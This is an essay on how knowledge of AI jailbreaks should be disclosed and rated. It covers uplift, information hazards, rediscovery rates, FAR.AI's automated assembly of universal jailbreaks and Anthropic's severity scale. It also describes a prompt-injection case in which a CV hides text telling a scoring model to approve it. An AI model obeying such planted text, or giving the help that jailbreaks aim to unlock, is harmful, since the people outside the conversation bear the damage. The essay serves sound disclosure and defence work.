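# Sharing Knowledge of AI Jailbreaks: Disclosure, Trusted Recipients and Onward Spread

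## What a jailbreak is and why knowledge of one is dual use

A jailbreak is a technique that makes an AI model give help its developer has tried to block. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer requests in ordinary text and increasingly write code and operate software for their users. Developers do not want these models to explain how to make nerve agents or write ransomware for anyone who asks, so they add safeguards, which are any measures that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help. Most jailbreaks work by wording a request so that the model answers it when it should have refused.

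Knowledge of a jailbreak is dual use because the developer needs it to repair the weakness and an attacker can use it to get help the model would otherwise refuse. This makes sharing awkward for the person who discovered the jailbreak, the finder. A description detailed enough to repair the weakness is often detailed enough to exploit it, and the finder cannot take it back after telling someone.

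### Safeguards and what gets past them

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. It also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and responses during a conversation and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. This "safety margin" annoys legitimate users but makes dangerous requests less likely to get through.

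The margin also complicates what counts as a jailbreak, since a technique can beat the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls that a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and it worries safety researchers most because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each step of a plan.

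The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had examined by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all built from simple public techniques. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was still holding out against universal jailbreaks at the end of June 2026, three weeks after its release.

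"Universal" refers to the range of requests a jailbreak works on. A cross-model jailbreak works on models from more than one developer, and a technique can have either property without the other. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that jailbreak prompts developed against one model may also work on other companies' models.

How much harm a given jailbreak can do depends heavily on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model beyond what other available tools already allow. People disagree about this in practice. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

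### Two things a jailbreak is not

In prompt injection, the attack most closely related to jailbreaking, the attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the likely victims are people outside the conversation.

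Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, and discusses jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison had already complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people confuse the two, and his note on the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls its grouping a misclassification. His distinction is more useful for disclosure. A company that builds a product on an LLM can protect itself against prompt injection by limiting what the model may do with untrusted text, but a person whom someone poisons with a jailbroken model's help has no such option.

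An ordinary software flaw is a defect in code that a programmer can usually find and remove. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping data and commands apart, and the attack then fails whatever the attacker types. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. Jailbreaks present a similar difficulty, because no single faulty line of code separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Anthropic says in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks.

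### Levels of jailbreak knowledge

"Knowing about a jailbreak" can mean anything from having heard a rumour to owning a program that jailbreaks models on demand. The levels below are ordered from least to most usable, and how much the knowledge helps defenders relative to attackers changes as it becomes more usable.

Disclosing only **that a jailbreak exists** lets customers and governments know that a safeguard has failed. The developer learns that it should look for the flaw, but not where, and attackers learn that there is one to find. For most models, attackers learn little from this, because AISI has found a jailbreak in every model it has tested. The disclosure is more informative when the model had resisted every previous attempt.

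**The class of weakness** is a general description of the kind of approach that worked. Other developers can check their own models for it, and researchers can design defences. It gives a skilled attacker a direction to search in but is little help to a novice. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the broad categories that succeeded, withholds the exact prompts and offers the full material to researchers on request. Its justification is that earlier literature had already described the categories, so naming them gave attackers nothing new. That reasoning would not apply to a class nobody had yet described.

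Someone who has **the method** can write their own working prompts. This is probably the most valuable level of knowledge for the developer, whose staff can use it to generate many variants and build a defence against the whole family instead of a single example. An attacker with the same knowledge no longer has to discover the method and only has to apply it.

AISI's testing gives some idea of how much work it can take to discover a jailbreak. Against one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. Against another, released six months later, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The second system also had stronger safeguards, so the difference in time can't be attributed to public knowledge alone. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop such an attack, and a published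 method saves the novice that time.

**A working prompt.** An attacker can now use the jailbreak by copying text, without understanding why the technique works. The developer gains an exact test case for confirming the report and checking later versions of the model. Otherwise, the prompt adds little to a good description of the method, and a developer that fixes only that prompt may leave the method intact. This step therefore favours attackers, especially unskilled ones.

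**An automated tool** can generate and refine jailbreaks without human involvement, as NIST's taxonomy describes. Defenders can run it against each new model before release and train classifiers on its output. Attackers can run it again after every fix, so it is the only item on the list that may remain useful after any one weakness is repaired.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks makes a similar distinction between obtaining a technique and using it. The "discoverability" score measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The "ease of weaponization" score measures how much effort an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Publishing a technique raises the first score, and a ready-made prompt can reduce the effort measured by the second.

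The harmful output that a jailbreak produces is a separate hazard from the jailbreak itself. If a finder gets a model to give correct instructions for a chemical weapon, those instructions stay just as dangerous after the developer blocks the technique, even though the prompt becomes much less useful. Few defenders need to see the instructions, apart from a specialist who judges whether they are accurate. That check matters because, as AISI cautions, a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether the answer is right. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want outputs and full prompts to stay confidential even where finders may publish their work in general terms.

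### Who wants the knowledge

The affected developer needs the jailbreak method, and preferably a working prompt, to fix the model. Other developers want to know whether their own models share the weakness, and the method is usually enough to check.

According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, governments want to know about jailbreaks so they can understand the risks of AI and help developers strengthen their safeguards. Governments can also act on what they learn. In June 2026, the US government's concern over one reported jailbreak led to a suspension of Fable 5.

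Researchers want to compare models and to build and test defences. For this they may need anything from the class of weakness to a full set of prompts. Journalists want to find out whether a developer's safety claims are true. They need good evidence that a jailbreak exists and an expert who can judge how serious it is, but they don't need instructions for reproducing it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes cybercriminals as already adept at bypassing the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning. If those reports are right, the skill has spread well beyond specialists, and a finder cannot assume that the people who would misuse a published technique are too unsophisticated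 to notice it.

### How developers fix a jailbreak, and why the fix is partial

A developer that can reproduce a reported technique can train the model further to refuse the requests it enables, build or adjust a classifier without changing the model, or act against accounts, for instance by banning users who appear to have malicious intent. NIST lists such bans among the standard responses. Developers often combine these measures. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training.

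After researchers at Amazon reported a technique for jailbreaking Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Safeguards can cause many false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later retuned the model's separate biology safeguards, the number of biology queries they diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A developer could block nearly every jailbreak by refusing nearly every request, so each fix has to be weighed against the loss of usefulness.

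The 99% figure also applies to only one technique. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly. A trained classifier does better because it can recognise variants it was not trained on, but how much better is disputed. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports their view that a fix can be quick, but it involved a single technique that unblocked only routine defensive work, so it is weak evidence about harder cases. Anthropic's draft scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and have no near-term remedy.

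Banning an account removes one user but leaves the technique working for everyone else. AISI found that some added safeguards protect only one subject, so the same model may be hard to jailbreak on biology and much easier on other subjects. A developer also cannot count on a more capable next model to solve the problem, because in AISI's comparison, general capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to the effort developers put into defence.

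Developers cannot make the usual repair to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they cannot update the copies people already have. Users can also switch off added classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

Anthropic said in its launch material for Fable 5 that full robustness to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* suspects that this is true for every provider, at least for now. Anthropic was defending its product when it wrote that statement, and a developer benefits if people believe that nobody can achieve full robustness. But AISI's unbroken run of successful attacks also supports this view, and AISI has no product to defend. Anthropic says it aims instead to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch those that succeed.

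### The questions a finder faces

So developers will keep needing reports, and many will describe weaknesses that a fix only partly closes. A finder has to decide several things, roughly in this order.

1. Should anyone else know? Silence leaves the weakness open, and someone who never heard of it may find the same technique anyway, which is independent rediscovery.
2. How dangerous is it? The answer turns on uplift, on how many harmful tasks the technique unblocks, and on how easily others could obtain and use it.
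3. How much detail should go out? Partial disclosure means publishing some facts while withholding what a reader would need to use the jailbreak.
4. Who should get the rest? Everyone the finder tells is a recipient, and recipients differ in what they need and how well they keep secrets.
5. What will stop recipients from passing it on? Onward spread puts the knowledge in the hands of people the finder did not choose.
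6. When should the public learn of it? In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately to those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The period of secrecy is an embargo.
7. On what terms should the finder report? A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but may require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids passing on what one learns or finds. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith research within stated rules.
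8. What if the technique works on several developers' models? The finder can approach each company separately or, where one exists, use a clearinghouse, an independent body that passes reports to all affected developers and coordinates publication.

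## Weighing the benefit of sharing against the harm

Most people who argue about publishing jailbreaks would accept that saying nothing leaves the weakness unfixed and that full publication informs attackers as well as the developer. They disagree about how many attackers would learn something new, how fast the developer would fix the flaw, and whether it would do so without public pressure.

### How true information does harm

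In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general problem its usual name. He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types he lists apply to jailbreaks.

In a data hazard, specific details create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is a working prompt. In an idea hazard, a capable reader can work out the details from the general idea alone. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. Someone who finds a jailbreak and describes only the type of weakness it exploits may still create an idea hazard.

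An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and has to search for the good ones, so anyone who points out the best ones does part of the search for him. This matters because people often defend publishing a jailbreak by saying it was on the internet anyway. Suppose a forum holds a thousand prompts, most of which no longer work. A researcher who tests them all and publishes the twenty that still work has given attackers new information, even though every prompt was already public.

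Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogues these harms but explicitly declines to weigh them against the benefits of information. A finder can therefore use his typology to identify what might go wrong, but not to decide whether to publish.

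### The two cases, premise by premise

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider AI research in general and ask whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more. They break this into smaller questions about whether each side would have had the knowledge anyway, whether each can understand it well enough to use it, and whether a fix exists and will reach everyone who needs it.

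By one account, the extra harm from publishing comes from attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. An elite hacking unit may gain nothing from a paper it could have written, and a person who cannot follow the paper gains nothing either. A working jailbreak prompt takes almost no skill to use, so publishing one brings many more people into the zone than publishing a description would.

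The case for open publication rests on four premises:

1. Attackers already have the technique or soon will, so publishing it costs little.
2. Defenders learn something from it that they can use.
3. Developers fix a flaw faster when the public knows about it.
4. Customers and governments need evidence to judge what developers claim about safety.

The case for withholding also has four:

1. Publication reaches attackers who would not have found the technique.
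2. Those attackers can do something with it that they could not do before.
3. The people able to fix the flaw can learn of it privately, and will act.
4. The secret holds until they have finished.

Some of these premises support less than their advocates want. The public's need for evidence is a good reason to announce that a safeguard failed and how badly, but rarely requires releasing the method. An attacker who can already get the same help from a search engine gains nothing from the jailbreak, which is why rating scales give so much weight to uplift.

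The evidence only partly supports the claim that developers will act on a private report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. If a report goes unread, keeping the jailbreak secret has had no benefit.

Shevlane and Dafoe also caution against assuming that disclosure favours defenders in AI research, as it often does in software security. The comparison is mixed for jailbreaks of hosted models. A new classifier protects every user at once, whereas a software patch does nothing on machines whose owners never install it. But a patch usually removes the flaw, while a classifier may only make the jailbreak harder to use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot deliver a fix to existing copies, so publishing loses much of its defensive benefit.

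### Do attackers already know?

The most direct evidence on this premise comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards. Gleave runs it, and he and Barton-Cooper cite this research. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried to break four leading models with mostly public material (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They gathered 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and a few of their own. They then wrote software that combines the blocks into complete attacks. The software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) specified another 500 by hand.

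The team tried every attack on each model with a small set of harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least half of the requests in a domain, the team tried it on a larger set, and if it passed that stage, on all 72 requests for that domain. The team called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a single domain, although many of the expert's attacks worked in three or more domains.

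| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, gives a figure of $14,000 for each of the models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. This is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists, not the amount FAR.AI spent on each model. All the costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. For anyone else, they show which models are harder to break, but they are not market prices.

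The tests also left out "dynamic" attacks, which adapt to the target's responses and can be more powerful, so a score of zero does not mean that a model is secure. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so the tests do not measure uplift. The counts of successful attacks are probably too low, because in a human-labelled sample the automated scoring missed about 24% of the successes and counted only about 2% of the failures as successes.

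The premise is largely true for Grok and Gemini, because an attacker with public ingredients and a modest budget could find a universal jailbreak without help from a new paper. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the successful attacks used ingredients that a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching.

But attackers may already know the component techniques without having an attack that works. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so in most cases they adapted the underlying mechanism instead. Choosing the right combination also mattered a great deal. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. A novice who has read the same forums does not have that expertise. FAR.AI evidently thinks the difference matters, since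 it removed operational details from its public report after showing developers the full version.

The premise fails for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least against this toolkit. Someone could know every building block in the collection and still have no universal jailbreak for either model. **A new technique therefore matters most against the best-defended models.** Publishing one that works on Grok might save a well-equipped attacker about $58, while one that works on Fable 5 might save them more than $14,000, or give them something they could not have found by this method however much they spent.

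Attackers can switch models. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses may get the same help from Grok. If so, a published Fable jailbreak adds danger only where Fable 5 is the more capable model. But if Google and xAI adopt the defences that their competitors already run, a technique that was nearly harmless to publish in July 2026 could become much more valuable to attackers. A finder who has tested a technique only on a poorly defended model also doesn't know how much publishing it would help attackers.

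### What defenders learn from one more jailbreak

Even a harmless publication needs some benefit to justify it, and one researcher complains that most jailbreak papers have very little. In 2025 the blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* argued that the field had become a new ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for higher scores. It criticizes papers that vary a known attack and report a success rate 5% higher. Its most common example is new role-play scenarios. The early work was valuable because it showed that refusal training could fail and that attackers could automate the search for failures. The post says that further variations don't reveal a new vulnerability.

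The post draws a comparison with buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. After the classic article on exploiting them, the influential work introduced fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or built defences against it. Security researchers did not publish hundreds of papers on slightly different overflows. The post also notes that researchers still test robustness with GCG, an early automated attack, and ignore its marginally better successors. It is hard to see the purpose of those improvements if defenders don't use them even for testing.

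A small variation on a known jailbreak teaches researchers and attackers little, but publishing the prompts may still help attackers. A developer may have blocked the old wording and not the new, so the new prompts can work for a few weeks.

Known attacks can reveal a lot about particular products. FAR.AI's study invented very few techniques, but it showed that two of the four companies lacked protection that the other two already had. That finding is useful to a customer choosing a model and embarrassing for the companies that did badly. It is also consistent with the post, which describes jailbreaks as a tool for evaluating security features. However, an evaluator can publish the scores without the prompts, so the usefulness of testing is a weak argument for releasing working attacks.

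### How long a secret lasts

The case for withholding depends on nobody else finding the technique before the developer fixes it. The two best-known estimates of how often other people rediscover software flaws, both from 2017, differ considerably.

The research organisation RAND studied about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, and the code for exploiting them. RAND's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that the exploits had an average life of 6.9 years and that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk of such a discovery in the first ninety days at less than 1%, although 40% of the flaws became public over the life of the dataset. It concludes that prompt disclosure would have fairly low benefits if the same pattern holds for governments'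 stockpiles.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted duplicate reports among 2,679 serious flaws in four software projects. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws, with rates ranging from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. In Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The studies used different samples of flaws. The RAND study drew on a single private collection, which Lawfare describes as small and possibly idiosyncratic. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the developer. They could observe duplicates mainly until a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that, and they couldn't see criminals who found a flaw and kept quiet. The records can also omit honest finders. Two groups independently found Heartbleed,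 a severe OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's vulnerability page credits only one of them.

Even for software, a low rediscovery rate doesn't settle whether to disclose a flaw. The slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) present two interpretations of RAND's results. One is that disclosing a flaw nobody else is likely to find gives only modest protection, which favours keeping it secret. The other is that any chance of rediscovery may be too much if the consequences are bad enough. RAND suggests that the rate may be low because flaws are so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, or because flaws are hard to find.

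For jailbreaks, it matters a lot which explanation is right. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok in 1,500 attempts, so blocking them one at a time would achieve little. It found none for Fable 5, so jailbreaks for that model are probably hard to find. Private reporting works best in such cases, because a jailbreak is more likely to stay secret and fixing it does more good.

The software percentages may not apply to jailbreaks. Rediscovery should be more common than in software, because anyone with an account can search for jailbreaks cheaply and automatically, and many searchers start from the same public material. But developers replace their models often, and a jailbreak may stop working before anyone else finds it. It is also unclear what should count as rediscovery. Two people who report a bug at the same place in the code have found the same bug, but two differently worded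 prompts may or may not exploit the same weakness. A usable estimate would need records of duplicate jailbreak reports, comparable to the bug trackers that Herr and colleagues used, and an agreed way of deciding which reports match.

### A rough calculation

A simple formula with assumed inputs illustrates how the speed of a fix trades off against the chance of rediscovery.

Suppose that no attacker has the technique when the finder reports it privately, that attackers rediscover it at a constant rate of λ per month, and that the developer fixes it after T months. The chance that attackers have it by month t is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over the whole period from the report to the fix gives the expected time in attackers' hands:

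T − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

If the finder publishes instead, attackers can use the technique from publication until the fix. If public pressure shortens the wait for a fix to T′ months, the exposure lasts T′ months.

This example assumes that λ = 0.1, which means a chance of rediscovery of about 10% in the first month, and that publication forces a fix in half a month. The 10% lies between the first-month rates that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome (6.9%) and Android (13.9%). If a private report takes three months to produce a fix, the expected exposure is 0.41 months, slightly less than with publication. If the fix takes six months, the expected exposure is 1.49 months, about three times as long as with publication. The table adds a rate close to RAND's and a much higher one that might apply to a weakly defended model.

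| Rediscovery rate λ (per month) | Exposure if the private fix takes 3 months | Exposure if it takes 6 months | Private fix time at which publishing does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 months | 0.09 months | 14.3 months |
| 0.1 | 0.41 months | 1.49 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 2.05 months | 5.00 months | 1.2 months |

At a rediscovery rate like RAND's, a finder could wait more than a year for the developer and still do better than by publishing. When rediscovery is quick, the finder should wait only about five weeks. The choice is easy when the developer acts quickly. Anthropic built its classifier against the technique from Amazon's researchers in under three weeks, and at λ = 0.1 the expected exposure over that wait is less than a day.

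The formula's biggest omission is the number of attackers, whom it treats as one party that either has the technique or lacks it. Rediscovery may give the technique to a single group with good reasons to keep quiet, while publication gives it to everyone who reads the paper. Suppose we count exposure separately for each attacker. In the six-month example, a private report results in 1.49 attacker-months of exposure if one group rediscovers the technique at this rate. Publishing adds half a month for every attacker who picks it up, so it is worse once three attackers do, and far more than three are likely to pick up a widely shared working prompt.

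Other simplifications in the formula favour secrecy. In the three-month example, publishing does as well as secrecy if there is a 4% chance that attackers already had the technique when the finder reported it. Recipients may leak the technique, which has the same effect as a higher λ. The formula also leaves out the benefit of publication alerting other developers whose models share the weakness.

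The constant rate probably makes secrecy look worse than it is. It implies a 45% chance of rediscovery within six months, about twice what Herr and colleagues observed for Android. Assuming that publicity produces a fix in two weeks also favors publication. Some jailbreaks have no near-term remedy, and for those T′ could be many months. Disclosure deadlines are meant to provide some of the benefit of public pressure without exposing the technique from the first day.

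### When several people hold the same secret

When several well-meaning people independently find the same jailbreak, any one of them can make it public. In *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that such a group is subject to a "unilateralist's curse", meaning that it acts more often than it should when each member relies on private judgement, even if everyone is trying to serve the common good.

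Suppose that publishing a certain jailbreak would be a mistake, and that ten finders each have a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%, even though none of them is reckless. The risk is lower if the finders tend to make the same mistakes, and falls to 10% if they always agree.

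*Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The finder who publishes is likewise the one with the most favourable view of publishing. So a finder who is inclined to publish, and suspects that others have the same technique and have stayed silent, should treat their silence as evidence against publishing. The evidence is weak because the others may not exist.

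Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in these situations. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the curse, in a version edited by Stefan Schubert (2022), lists practical ways to follow it. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, or its members can talk to each other before acting or defer to what the others believe or do. All of these are difficult for people who find jailbreaks, because they usually don't know who else has the technique, and asking around could spread it. They can still consult one or two experienced people, and can often describe the likely harm without explaining the method.

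The standard objection is that conformity also suppresses justified warnings. Suppose ten finders vote and publish only if at least six agree. With the 10% error rate above, they almost never publish wrongly. Now suppose the public needs to know because the developer has ignored every report, and each finder has a 40% chance of recognising this. If they act independently, at least one will almost certainly publish a warning. Under the voting rule, they publish the warning only about 17% of the time.

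*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not bear out their principle. That is a serious concession for a general rule about when to act. It matters less for a rule that covers only working jailbreaks, because anyone who finds one can say publicly that a safeguard has failed and that the developer has not responded, while leaving the decision about releasing the method to more than one person.

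## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

When a finder reports that a safeguard has failed, the developer, its customers and the government need to know how serious the failure is. In June 2026 they had no agreed way to judge this, and a disagreement about one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. They were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partnership for defensive cybersecurity.

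Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

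Anthropic says that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only unlocked work in the safety margin, where its classifiers block work that is probably harmless.

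The administration saw a national security risk. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that officials feared Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, added to their alarm. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the government reasoned that if people can jailbreak a frontier model into producing offensive cyber capabilities, these may end up in the wrong hands. When Anthropic brought in an outside security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, the administration described the researcher as a "radical Democrat", a label that has no bearing on whether Amazon's concerns were justified.

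Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. She said the findings involved prompts designed to support defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. She argued that any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, because the classifier that Anthropic eventually added interrupts more routine coding and debugging.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, which Moussouris and nearly 150 others signed. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, he says the White House was alarmed that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates a vulnerability. Attackers can use this code as a blueprint, but security teams also use it to work out how to protect their systems. Stamos says only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept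 into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could all do what Amazon had reported.

The main dispute was about uplift, and the published evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report. It does not show how much further the same technique would have taken someone who tried it on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter, so an official could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still worry about those targets.

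The parties also disagreed about whether writing a proof of concept is dangerous in itself. Anthropic called the reported behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet the guide to its classifiers that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return lists exploit development as high-risk, a category Anthropic expects to block until it can better restrict access to legitimate users. The guide lists finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk. Most of what Amazon reported seems low-risk by this standard, but the one piece of exploit code is harder to classify.

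### Anthropic's severity scale

The same document contains an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to develop a common scoring system and a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon is therefore helping to write the rules developers would use to judge reports like its own.

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

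**Capability gain** is Anthropic's term for uplift. The score is zero if the jailbreak gives attackers no more capability than the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and other AI models. The maximum is 4, for output that is at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few answers that work.

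**Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Breadth matters partly because a real attack often has several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them.

**Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort an attacker needs once they have the technique. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. This criterion concerns skill in using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use might still produce output that would impress an expert hacker.

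**Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique that is public or trivial to find gets the highest score. One that takes months of specialist work and/or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, mentions an intermediate case in which standard red-team effort would uncover the technique.

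Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which helps explain why it adds the points together. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so if each point meant three times as much danger, two extra points would mean nine times as much, whichever axes they came from.

In Anthropic's system, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, and the grader ignores the other three scores. Such a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, so it is no threat however many people know about it, but a plain sum would still give it points for being public, broad and easy to use.

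For everything else, the sum sets a minimum level, which a grader may raise but never lower. A grader might raise it because the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or because the jailbreak combines with other unfixed weaknesses into something materially worse.

Mitchell gives an example from each end of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields an SQL injection example found in common tutorials as CJS-0. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were sound, the technique's capability gain would be at or near zero, and a gain of zero would end the grading at that point.

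### One answer, two ratings

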